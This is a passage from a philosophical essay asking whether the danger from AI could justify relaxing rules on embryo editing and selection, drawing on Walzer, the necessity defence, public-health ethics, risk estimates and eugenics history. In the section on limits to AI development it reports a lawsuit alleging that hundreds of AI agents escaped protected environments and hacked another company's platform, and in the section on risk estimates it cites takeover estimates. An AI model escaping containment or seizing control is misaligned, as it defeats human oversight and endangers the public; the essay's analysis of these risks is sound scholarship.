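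Enhancement is hard to justify if the danger must be imminent, because a danger that close would probably arrive before the enhanced children grew up. Advocates could reply that imminence matters only as a sign that there is no time to try anything else. This seems right, but then they must show that there are no good alternatives.

They could also object that Walzer set his standard for deliberately killing innocent people, which nobody is proposing here. He had himself been more permissive in a 1973 article, where his examples included torturing a suspected terrorist to save hundreds of people and promising corrupt building contracts in exchange for votes. It is sensible to require a smaller emergency for a smaller wrong. But a sliding scale is easy to abuse when the person who wants to break the rule also judges how serious the emergency is. Primoratz, a philosopher who finds even Walzer's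 mature view too vague, defends a similar but much stricter one, on which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. (Philosophers call the general idea, that rights hold until the cost of respecting them becomes extremely high, threshold deontology.)

Who claims the exemption also matters. Walzer gives it to political leaders because protecting the community is their job. A start-up that edits embryos abroad has no such job, and nobody elected it. The encyclopedia reasonably asks why only states should qualify, when a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may face an emergency just as desperate. But if anyone who believes AI will kill everyone can claim the exemption, it might cover sabotaging a data centre as well as unsafe embryo editing. Most advocates of enhancement would reject the sabotage, so they would need to explain why the editing is different.

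### Dirty hands

Walzer thought that leaders who order such bombing do the right thing and are still guilty of a wrong, which he called the problem of dirty hands. The philosopher Kai Nielsen argued that this is a contradiction. He thought that people who choose the lesser of two evils do nothing wrong, although they may feel guilty. Absolutists instead avoid the contradiction by denying that any emergency makes it right to kill innocent people intentionally.

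Whatever one thinks of the paradox, Walzer is right that a good reason for harming someone does not settle what they are owed afterwards. If a developer edited a hundred embryos in a genuine emergency and two of the children became seriously ill, those two would have a complaint even if the edits had helped to save the world, because other people risked the children's health for everyone's benefit. They would be owed at least lifelong medical care and an honest account of what happened. Walzer also wanted some penalty or public shame for leaders with dirty hands, though his critics think it unfair to punish people for doing what they had to do. For enhancement, it seems more useful to set aside money for the children's care before anyone edits an embryo.

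The encyclopedia adds that people who plead necessity should also try to change the circumstances that led to the crisis. Advocates of enhancement often do. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for an AI halt. Benson-Tilsen, in Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), says that people must stop developing AGI and should stigmatize it in the same way as gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. An investor who financed the most advanced AI and then cited its dangers as a reason to edit embryos would have a much weaker plea.

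### The necessity defence

The law has its own version of this idea. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* explains that the necessity defence excuses illegal conduct intended to prevent a more serious harm. The lawyer for the activist, Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue that the danger from AI justified blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in February 2025. California's standard jury instructions require defendants to show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and did not contribute substantially to the emergency. They must also have believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have to agree.

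According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the protesters chained the front door shut and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the jury convicted Kaufmyn, one of the protesters, on all four counts, even though the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified for her. The judge later dismissed one count over free-speech concerns, and she received 14 days in jail. We can't infer from the verdict what the jurors thought about AI, because they could have accepted everything Russell said and still concluded that she had a legal way to protest, or that blocking one door would not prevent extinction.

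Someone who edited embryos illegally because of the risk from AI would probably fare no better. They could have worked on alignment, confined their experiments to cells or campaigned to change the law. Courts are also reluctant to allow the defence when legislators have already decided the question. In 2001, for example, the US Supreme Court refused to recognize medical necessity as an exception to the federal ban on distributing cannabis, because Congress had ruled one out. Many countries have specifically banned editing embryos for reproduction. However, the defence applies only to individuals who have broken the law, so its limits don't prevent a government from changing the law if it becomes convinced that the danger is grave enough.

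### Tests from public health

The most useful tests for a government come from public health, where officials sometimes have to restrict people's freedom to protect others. *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) proposes five. A measure should be likely to achieve its goal (effectiveness), and its benefits should outweigh the moral considerations it infringes, such as liberty and privacy (proportionality). It should be necessary, and should infringe those considerations as little as possible. Officials should also explain and justify it to the people it affects. Those who want to use force bear the burden of proof, and a voluntary programme takes priority over a mandatory one if it would achieve the goal.

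Current embryo selection is not effective enough to meet the standard, because a gain of a few IQ points is very unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe. Whether stronger methods would meet it depends on disputed facts about biology, timing and how enhanced people would behave. Even a 1-in-10 chance of success would fall short, since the standard requires that a method will probably work. Advocates might fairly say that this requirement makes more sense for tuberculosis than for extinction, because a 1-in-10 chance of saving everyone would be worth a great deal.

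But if a small chance of success is enough, proportionality is too easy to satisfy. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average. If a thousand children were born from the first edited embryos and one in fifty became seriously ill, twenty would suffer. By this arithmetic the edits are clearly worthwhile, but so are many things that almost everyone would condemn. The framework includes the other tests to prevent such conclusions, because it was not meant to be a purely utilitarian approach that stopped at effectiveness and proportionality.

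What public justification requires depends on who is acting. Childress and colleagues allow private groups more freedom than governments because private groups do not have to justify themselves to all citizens, but still expect them to disclose conflicts of interest. Benson-Tilsen does well by this standard because he publishes his reasons and a long list of objections to them. A company that secretly wanted to raise intelligence while telling the public that it only wanted to prevent disease would fail the standard, and Urnov accuses embryo editors of something similar. A state programme would need reasons that citizens who doubt the danger from AI could reasonably accept, and no government has yet tried to give any.

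Officials also have to consider the precedent they set. Childress and colleagues give the example of HIV screening, which could affect later decisions about genetic screening. If a government relaxed the safety rules for embryo editing because of AI, others could ask for similar exceptions, citing a future pandemic or a rival country's enhancement programme.

### What else could reduce the danger

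The two remaining tests, necessity and least infringement, are logically equivalent, as Allen and Selgelid (2017) argue in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*. A measure passes either test if no equally effective measure is less morally objectionable. Paying people with tuberculosis to finish their treatment is better than locking them up if it works as well. If locking them up works better, the test does not determine which to choose. A measure can also fail if several milder ones together would work as well. In a debate about banning trans fats, for example, one critic suggested that education and food labels might be enough.

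Childress and colleagues ask only for a good-faith belief supported by reasons, so advocates can meet the test without trying everything else first. Walzer was suspicious of terrorists who called their violence a last resort, because they had usually not worked through the other options. That charge would be unfair to Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years on alignment, or to MIRI, which has worked on both alignment and a treaty. But a few people's lack of success does not show that nobody else can succeed.

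Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, mainly objects to the alternatives to enhancement because nobody knows how to align AGI, stop AI progress for good, persuade nearly everyone to leave AGI alone for a century, or make society much saner. He concludes that all of these require more brainpower. That may be right, but humanity could put more brainpower into these problems without enhancing anyone.

The obvious first alternative to enhancement is to recruit more people to work directly on alignment. Even if 10,000 children each gained 30 IQ points, only about 1,600 of them would have IQs above 145. At least a million people already have IQs that high, so persuading one in 600 of them to work on alignment would bring in just as many. They could begin within a few years, and recruiting them would put no child at risk. Persuading them might be difficult, but enhanced children would also have to choose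 this work.

Recruitment cannot supply people more able than anyone now alive. Enhancement is therefore necessary only if alignment is too hard for all existing people, including those who have never tried to solve it. Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky believe something like this. It could be true, but years of slow progress by a small field are weak evidence for it.

**Limits on AI development** would reduce the danger more directly, and some groups are seeking them in court. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November 2026 to freeze development of the most advanced systems. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected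 environments in July and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Even if the groups win, a Californian court cannot stop developers in China, so a lasting halt would still require an international agreement.

Such a halt would also have moral drawbacks. It would restrict research and trade and require governments to monitor computing for decades, and people might die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. A safe and voluntary enhancement programme might well infringe fewer people's freedom. Allen and Selgelid warn against judging measures by their general kind. A ban usually restricts people more than a tax does, but a tax of a million percent on sugary drinks would in effect be a ban. Likewise, the comparison between a halt and an enhancement programme depends on the details of each. However, lawmakers can lift a mistaken halt, which makes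 it easier to reverse than a gene-editing error that a child has to live with.

Most advocates want both a halt and enhancement. Allen and Selgelid support them on this point, arguing that the test should apply only when people must choose a single measure, because several measures together may do more good than the mildest one alone. A halt could even make enhancement more valuable. If the risk of catastrophe without a halt were 30 percent, and so little time remained that enhanced people would prevent only one catastrophe in a hundred, enhancement would reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If a halt cut the risk to 10 percent and gave enhanced people enough time to prevent one in ten of the remaining catastrophes, enhancement would reduce it by one percentage point. This is a good reason to research enhancement during a halt.

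Better institutions could make either approach more likely to succeed. Benson-Tilsen says that good government is hard to achieve because a country gets few chances to redesign it, so reformers have to think carefully in advance. But many proposals for governing AI, such as outside inspection, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, are familiar from other industries. The main obstacles are rivalry and money, and he says elsewhere that regulation depends more on legwork than on brilliance. He also points to centuries of improvement in health, welfare and liberty, which he thinks may be due to growing material abundance. Societies made these gains without selecting embryos. Institutional improvement may still be too slow, since AI companies release new systems every few months, but enhancement is slower than most political reforms.

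Education and health measures can raise ability directly. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each additional year of schooling raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, which is similar to the gain from one round of embryo selection, though some of it may reflect particular skills rather than general ability. Adding iodine to salt and removing lead from children's surroundings also protect developing brains, and few people object to either. These measures can reach children already born, while embryo selection is available only to couples using IVF. So if the aim is a gain of a few points, embryo selection fails the test of necessity. But no school or health programme is likely to add 30 points to the IQs of children who are already healthy and well taught. Any gain would also help AI companies recruit capable staff, as well as helping safety researchers.

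Enhancement therefore passes the test only if dealing with the danger requires abilities that nobody now has, and if the alternatives can delay the danger for decades but not end it. Both conditions could be true, and if they are, the test would justify serious research and eventually a voluntary programme using safe methods. It would not justify skipping safety trials, because using the alternatives for a few more years would allow the same benefit with less harm to children.

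### Time limits and review

Emergency measures often outlast the emergency. On Walzer's account, the heaviest bombing of German cities came after the danger that had justified the first raids had passed. Officials get used to their powers, and organizations form that depend on them. The same would probably happen if a government relaxed the rules on embryo editing because of AI. Clinics would invest in the technique, and parents would want for their second child what they had chosen for their first. Both would have reasons to keep the relaxed rules even if the danger from AI disappeared.

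The usual proposed safeguards are time limits and independent review, but their record is mixed. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents were still renewing the 1979 emergency over Iran more than forty years later. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave many new surveillance powers an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. One that remained temporary, an expanded power to demand business records, lapsed in 2020. Time limits seem to work better when a measure ends by default and extending it requires a difficult vote.

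A government could apply this to embryo editing by licensing a fixed number of births and allowing no more without a new vote. Independent doctors could monitor the children and stop the programme if too many became ill. A separate panel could review the danger from AI, and the licence would end if the danger receded or if enhanced people clearly could not grow up in time.

Such limits would contain some harms much better than others. They could end an exemption from safety trials within a few years, before many children had been born, but they could not undo an edit, which people would pass on to their own children long after the law expired. Reviewers could check after five years whether the children were healthy, but they would need about twenty more to find out whether any of them could help with alignment. A government that wanted proof of success before renewing the programme would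 therefore have to end it too early, and one that renewed it without proof would be relying on the original emergency to justify it for a generation.

Many advocates, including Benson-Tilsen, would want parents to keep using the technology after the emergency ended. An emergency licence is a poor way to achieve this, because its justification ends with the emergency. For permanent use, advocates would need to persuade regulators and the public that the methods are safe and worthwhile under ordinary rules.

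## Whether an uncertain catastrophe can override rights

Relaxing the rules on embryo editing because of AI would put particular people at risk to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen and that enhancement might not prevent. Whether this is permissible depends on what rights those people have and how much these two uncertainties weaken the case for overriding those rights.

### Whose rights are at stake

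The future child has the most serious claim. We normally think nobody may expose a child to a risk of grave injury unless the child stands to gain, as a sick child does from a dangerous operation. Editing a healthy embryo for intelligence is harder to defend this way. The child might benefit from being more intelligent, but few parents would accept a one-in-fifty chance of serious illness in return for 10 IQ points.

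Parents' rights can support enhancement as well as limit it. Liberal societies let people decide whether and with whom to have children, and supporters of enhancement think this freedom extends to choosing which of their own embryos to implant. If they are right, a ban on selecting for intelligence needs to be justified, and advocates of selection don't need to appeal to an emergency. The same freedom is a weaker defence of editing embryos, because a right to choose among one's embryos does not obviously include a right to endanger the resulting child. It also protects couples who don't want to use the technology.

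The objections about coercion and inequality also concern people's rights. If couples felt obliged to select embryos, women would bear most of the physical burden, since IVF requires hormone injections and a minor operation to collect the eggs. Families who could not afford enhancement would still have a complaint despite the danger from AI, though a programme that needed as many very able people as possible would have good reason to cover these families' costs.

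### Children who would not otherwise have existed

The child's claim is hard to state. Suppose a couple implants the embryo with the best score for schooling, and their daughter later develops bipolar disorder, which this kind of selection may make slightly more likely. If her parents had chosen another embryo, she would never have been born, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that their choice made her worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

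Editing is different because the embryo already exists. If a laboratory makes a harmful edit, the child can complain that she would otherwise have been born healthy. This assumes she would have been the same person without the edit, which is plausible for one change and probably for several hundred, since she would have grown from the same embryo. Her complaint holds even if her parents created the embryo only because editing was available, since the laboratory could still have left its DNA alone.

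However, some proposed kinds of editing are closer to selection. A child conceived from eggs or sperm grown from edited stem cells would not exist without the procedure, and neither would a child born after ten rounds of iterated embryo selection. The health of such children is especially uncertain, yet they would find it hardest to argue that the procedure had harmed them.

Few philosophers conclude that parents and laboratories may therefore do as they like. Parfit thought it was objectionable to choose the child with worse prospects, even if the choice was worse for nobody. On his view, the problem is a worse outcome rather than a violated right, so a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh it fairly easily. Others think a child can have a complaint without being worse off, for example if a company created her while hiding evidence that she was likely to fall ill. They can say her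 rights were violated, but they have to explain what those rights protect her from, if not from being made worse off. On either view, risky editing is harder to justify by appeal to an emergency than selection is.

### Absolute rights under uncertainty

Deontologists hold that an act can be wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. *Duty and Doubt* gives the standard example of killing an innocent person and using their organs to save five others. Absolutists believe no benefit could justify such an act. If exposing a child to grave danger for other people's sake is absolutely wrong, it makes no difference whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent or 99 percent.

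The likelihood of harm to the child does matter, and this is difficult for absolutists. Nearly everything people do has some small chance of injuring someone. A rule against taking any such chance would forbid driving to work, while a rule that applied only when injury was certain would permit almost any experiment. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. Suppose intentionally killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but killing a would-be murderer to save the victims is not. An absolutist might say that shooting is permissible if one is sure enough that the skier is guilty.

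Jackson and Smith object that this leads to absurd dilemmas. Suppose shooting someone requires 95 percent certainty of guilt, and two skiers are each about to start a separate avalanche and are each 96 percent likely to be guilty. Shooting either one is permissible. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that both are guilty is only about 92 percent, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

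Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, answer that the rule exists to protect individuals. Each skier may raise an objection to being shot, which is stronger the more likely that skier is to be innocent. No further person, made up of both skiers, could object to the pair of shots, so if each shot is permissible, both are.

With embryo editing, everyone knows that the children are innocent, and the doubt is about whether the edit will injure them. The reasoning carries over all the same. Suppose that a 1 percent chance of serious illness is low enough to impose on one child. A programme that edits 100 embryos then has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one child seriously ill, but if Aboodi and colleagues are right, it violates nobody's rights merely by being large. (The expected number of sick children can still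 be a reason against it.)

The same focus on individuals also means that a low average risk does not justify haste. Suppose the first ten children each face a 20 percent risk, and what doctors learn from them reduces the risk to 0.1 percent for the next thousand. The average risk is only about 0.3 percent, but the first ten are entitled to object to the 20 percent risk they faced, and pointing to the later children's safety does not answer their objection.

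### Thresholds and expected value

Threshold deontologists think a right can be overridden when respecting it would have terrible enough consequences. Their threshold is how bad those consequences must be, whereas the 95 percent in the skier case is how sure one must be of the facts. Nearly all threshold deontologists would allow editing a few embryos if it were certain to prevent human extinction, even if some of the children would fall ill.

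When the catastrophe is only probable, threshold deontologists can require that overriding the right would probably prevent it, or they can multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them and ask whether the result is above the threshold. On the second method, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving eight billion people would count as saving 80 million.

The first version is too strict for extinction, as the public-health test of effectiveness was. The second is closer to how governments already think about dams and vaccines, but it gives less protection than it seems to. If the chance of success is one in a hundred, any child who falls ill will almost certainly have suffered for nothing. Unlike an adult volunteer in a medical trial, an edited child never chose to accept that possibility. I think the most defensible position lies between the two, with a higher threshold when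 success is unlikely or its estimated likelihood is little more than a guess.

Expected-value reasoning has no threshold for overriding rights. The best option is the one with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Violating rights matters only because of the consequences, such as the suffering of sick children or the loss of public trust in medicine. On this view, the emergency argument depends on a calculation, which still has to use the right number.

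### The reduction in risk

The rights of edited children should be weighed against the amount by which enhancement would reduce the risk from AI. People who make the emergency argument often begin with the total risk instead. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may feel that almost anything is permissible, even though editing children would not eliminate that chance.

Suppose that in 30 percent of the cases where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, an enhanced cohort would be grown up in time to help, and that its work would then prevent one catastrophe in twenty. The reduction is

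20% × 30% × 5% = 0.3 percentage points

The risk falls from 20 percent to 19.7 percent. This assumes that the cohort can only help. If it is 70 percent likely to help and 30 percent likely to do equal harm, for instance by joining AI companies and speeding up their work, the net reduction is

0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12 percentage points

That is about one chance in 830 of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. If the chance of helping were 45 percent, with a 55 percent chance of equal harm, enhancement would raise the risk by 0.03 points. Evidence about which research would gain more from smarter people could easily change someone's estimate by that much.

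A higher estimate of AI risk does not always increase the benefit of enhancement either. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent but expects the catastrophe soon might give the cohort a 2 percent chance of arriving in time. If the other numbers are unchanged and enhancement has no chance of doing harm, it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If someone else puts the risk at 10 percent but expects the catastrophe later, and gives the cohort a 60 percent chance of arriving in time, the reduction is 0.3 percentage points, six times as large.

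The benefit of overriding rights also includes only the risk reduction that couldn't be achieved while respecting them. If a programme that skipped safety trials would lower the risk by 0.12 points, and one that waited for them would lower it by 0.10 without endangering anyone unnecessarily, then skipping the trials gains only 0.02 points.

The second version of the threshold compares lives saved with children seriously harmed. Cutting the risk by 0.12 percentage points, with eight billion people alive, saves 9.6 million lives on average. If this takes 10,000 edited children and one in fifty becomes seriously ill, 200 children are harmed, or one for every 48,000 lives saved. Someone who would allow serious harm to one child to save 10,000 people would approve, but someone who required a million would not. If skipping the trials caused all 200 illnesses but gained only the extra 0.02 points,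 the figure would fall to 8,000 lives per sick child, and both would refuse.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

The 20 percent in this example is within the enormous range of published estimates. Some of these come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters exchanged arguments over several months, as Hadshar and the institute describe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a later project with 22 people who disagreed strongly. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an expert panel's views from May and June 2026 for two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress to 2030.

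| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers | Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction | about 5% |
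| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The most alarming recent figures come from Paul Christiano, who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own are in charge, and that people trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many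 people would die. This is not the same as extinction, so his figures are not directly comparable with most of those in the table.

Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In the collaboration, both groups answered the same question, yet the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. Replacing the 20 percent in the calculation with the sceptics' 0.12 percent reduces the net benefit of enhancement from 0.12 percentage points to about 0.0007 percentage points.

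Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting human extinction, so there is no direct way to tell whether superforecasters or experts are better at it. Superforecasters have an impressive record on other questions but have badly underestimated AI progress. Many AI risk experts chose the subject because they were already worried. The response format can also affect forecasts. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, answers differed greatly depending on whether people had to give a percentage or odds. An institute employee who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought this affected the tournament's own forecasters less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities.

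These estimates make it unreasonable to treat the danger as science fiction, and a 2 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity would justify a great deal of research and regulation. But one informed group's estimate is 170 times another's, so the estimates cannot show that the danger has passed a threshold for overriding someone's rights. The other numbers in the calculation are even less certain, because no panel has forecast how likely an enhanced cohort is to prevent a catastrophe.

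The panel's figures give a rough idea of how much of the danger would remain by the time such a cohort grew up. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk at 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. A child born in 2036 would turn 25 in 2061. If the risk after 2050 is spread evenly, about 3.9 percentage points would remain at that date, and preventing one catastrophe in twenty would remove 0.2 points. In the slow scenario, where the estimates are 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100, the same method gives 0.04 points. These results are approximate because the method subtracts one median from another. Recent progress looks more like the rapid scenario, which favours the emergency argument. Christiano's estimate does not support it, because a child conceived today would be about two years old when his three years ended.

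### Very small chances of very large benefits

A critic might say that one chance in 830 is too small to matter, or that it is absurd to gamble with children's health on such odds. An advocate might reply that much smaller chances would be enough when the future of humanity is at stake. Philosophers have debated the general question for some time.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches how to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the donation has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected-value reasoning favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough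 to make the gamble better.

Most people find this incredible. Wilkinson replies that our instincts about small probabilities are poor. Jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1-in-a-million chance. He also argues that the alternatives are stranger. One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how valuable the world can be, so that each extra happy life adds less as the total approaches the cap. But to choose between two charities, a donor would then need to know how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, even though neither charity can affect that number.

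Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why there is no comfortable answer. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working. She accepts, since ten times the life seems worth a tiny risk. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

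Each exchange looked sensible, but together they lead to disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. On a reckless theory, she should accept the whole series. On a timid theory, she should at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks the common-sense refusal to be fanatical is still defensible, because some of the arguments against it defeat only its less plausible versions and the rest raise equally serious problems for fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the intermediate view that rational people may differ widely, within limits, in how much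 weight they give to long shots.

Enhancement is a much less exotic gamble than any of these. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in 830, and nobody calls them fanatical. A rule of ignoring outcomes with less than, say, one chance in 10,000 would not help the critic, because an AI catastrophe, at 20 percent, is far above that threshold. Enhancement changes that probability only slightly, but as Tarsney points out, most rules for ignoring small probabilities still give full weight to small changes of this kind.

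The better criticism is that the one-in-830 figure is poorly supported. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, but the net benefit of enhancement depends on several guesses, and a modest change in one of them makes it negative. Larger stakes do not solve this problem, because if enhancement might raise the risk, they increase the possible harm in the same proportion as the possible benefit.

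### Counting future generations

Fanaticism becomes a practical issue when advocates add future people to the total. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. By that standard, a reduction of 0.12 percentage points would be worth at least 12 trillion lives.

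Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such figures are inflated. To live all 10¹⁶ lives, humanity would have to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Preventing one catastrophe would not guarantee this, because others could follow. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million per century. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction therefore applies to the total risk over all those centuries, and people alive today have little control over most of them.

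Thorstad also argues that these calculations ignore background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. One well-known estimate, on its most favourable model, put the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to $50–200 if humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, and further to $250–1,000 if the programme reduces the risk only in the present century. That compares badly with about $100 for the best global health charities. His third criticism is that the calculations assume a large future population, when standard demographic models allow a significant chance that the population will shrink to well below a billion.

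The same correction applies to enhancement. Suppose the population is always ten billion, each person lives for a hundred years, and humanity would last a million years if it survived this century. Reducing this century's risk by 0.12 percentage points then adds 120 billion lives on average. If the risk is instead 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and the same reduction adds about 60 million lives, 2,000 times fewer. Reducing risk this century is therefore less valuable if later centuries are also dangerous.

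An advocate can answer that the present danger is exceptional and that the risk will fall very low once humanity has learned to live with powerful technology. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and mostly sets it aside. If it is right, most of the lost value is restored, but nobody knows whether it is. Advocates usually reply that even a small chance of it being right makes the expected value enormous. That reply relies on the kind of reasoning that critics of fanaticism reject.

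Threshold deontologists face a further difficulty. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, even a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting it counts as saving a million people. Almost any project that claimed to reduce existential risk would then pass a threshold of a million lives, and a right that could be overridden so easily would protect nobody. Threshold deontologists can avoid this by requiring a reasonable chance of success, or by counting only people who are alive now or will exist whatever we do. The argument for the second option is that people who never come to exist cannot complain about it.

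That argument also limits what advocates can say about embryo selection. Some want to argue both that a child chosen as an embryo has no complaint, because she would not otherwise have existed, and that the loss of countless future generations outweighs the rights of people living now. But if only people who would be worse off can have a complaint, the generations that extinction would prevent have none either. If their loss matters even though it is worse for none of them, then choosing a child with worse prospects when a healthier one was possible matters too.

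## Crisis claims in the history of eugenics

Threshold deontologists believe a government may override people's rights when a danger is grave enough, but someone in power has to decide when that is. The history of eugenics gives reason to worry about such decisions. Eugenicists hoped to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others. They often warned that their nation faced disaster if it did nothing, and some governments later violated people's rights on an enormous scale. If the warnings led to these violations, people should be suspicious of any new argument for trying to avert a catastrophe by producing more intelligent children.

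The commenter titotal raised a related worry that an anxious society might make enhancement obligatory. Examples of frightened eugenicists are not enough to show that fear caused the abuses of eugenics. The fear would have to have come before the proposed remedy, prompted it, and led people to give up a protection that would otherwise have prevented the abuse.

### Torres's accusation

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic who links AI risk to eugenics, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using AI safety to hide a transhumanist aim of replacing our species with superior digital beings. Torres calls this "digital eugenics". The article does not accuse them of inventing the danger. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building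 one. Torres also wants a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt until it is safe to continue.

The evidence comes mostly from their other statements. According to a footnote in a 2024 MIRI report, it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he added that people do not face this choice. Torres says the pair also count posthuman descendants as "humanity", so that our own species could disappear without human extinction, as they define it.

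These statements show that Yudkowsky hopes for a future most readers of his book would find very strange, and Torres can fairly complain that the book doesn't tell them this. But MIRI published the footnote, Yudkowsky made his remarks in public conversations, and the two men openly recommend enhancement in their online supplement. Torres's claim that they want superintelligence as soon as possible is also hard to reconcile with their campaign for a halt that might last decades.

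In another remark, more relevant to enhancement, Yudkowsky wondered whether having ordinary children would be ethical once transhuman children were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a disabled child. People who thought this way could put pressure on parents even if AI posed no danger. Torres could be right about what Yudkowsky and Soares want even if the charge about what frightened people will permit in an emergency is wrong, and vice versa.

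### Degeneration and the unfit recruits

The French psychiatrist Bénédict Augustin Morel turned the fear of national decline into a medical theory in 1857. He thought that drink, bad air and poor food damaged people's nerves, and that each new generation inherited the damage in a worse form. Nervousness in one generation might become epilepsy or hysteria in the next and insanity in the third. The fourth would be severely disabled and sterile, and the family would die out.

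On this theory, degenerate families were a tragedy but not much of a threat to others, since they died out. Morel's remedies were mainly better hygiene and moral instruction. Later writers kept the idea of hereditary decline but came to believe that the people they considered inferior were having more children than everyone else. This belief made decline an emergency, because it implied that the nation would get worse every generation until somebody intervened. According to *From Eminent Men to Excellent Universities*, fear of biological degeneration was an important motive for the eugenics movement, and anxiety about the decline of the British Empire added to the interest in heredity.

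In Britain the alarm grew after the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when the army turned away many volunteers. The Spectator (1904) described public unease about the deterioration of "our race" and reported that rejections for various ailments had risen from 16.3 percent in 1900 to 24.77 percent in the first nine months of 1903. General Sir Frederick Maurice estimated that of every five men who wanted to enlist, only two remained effective soldiers after two years. He warned that no nation had long stayed great and free once its army ceased to represent its manhood.

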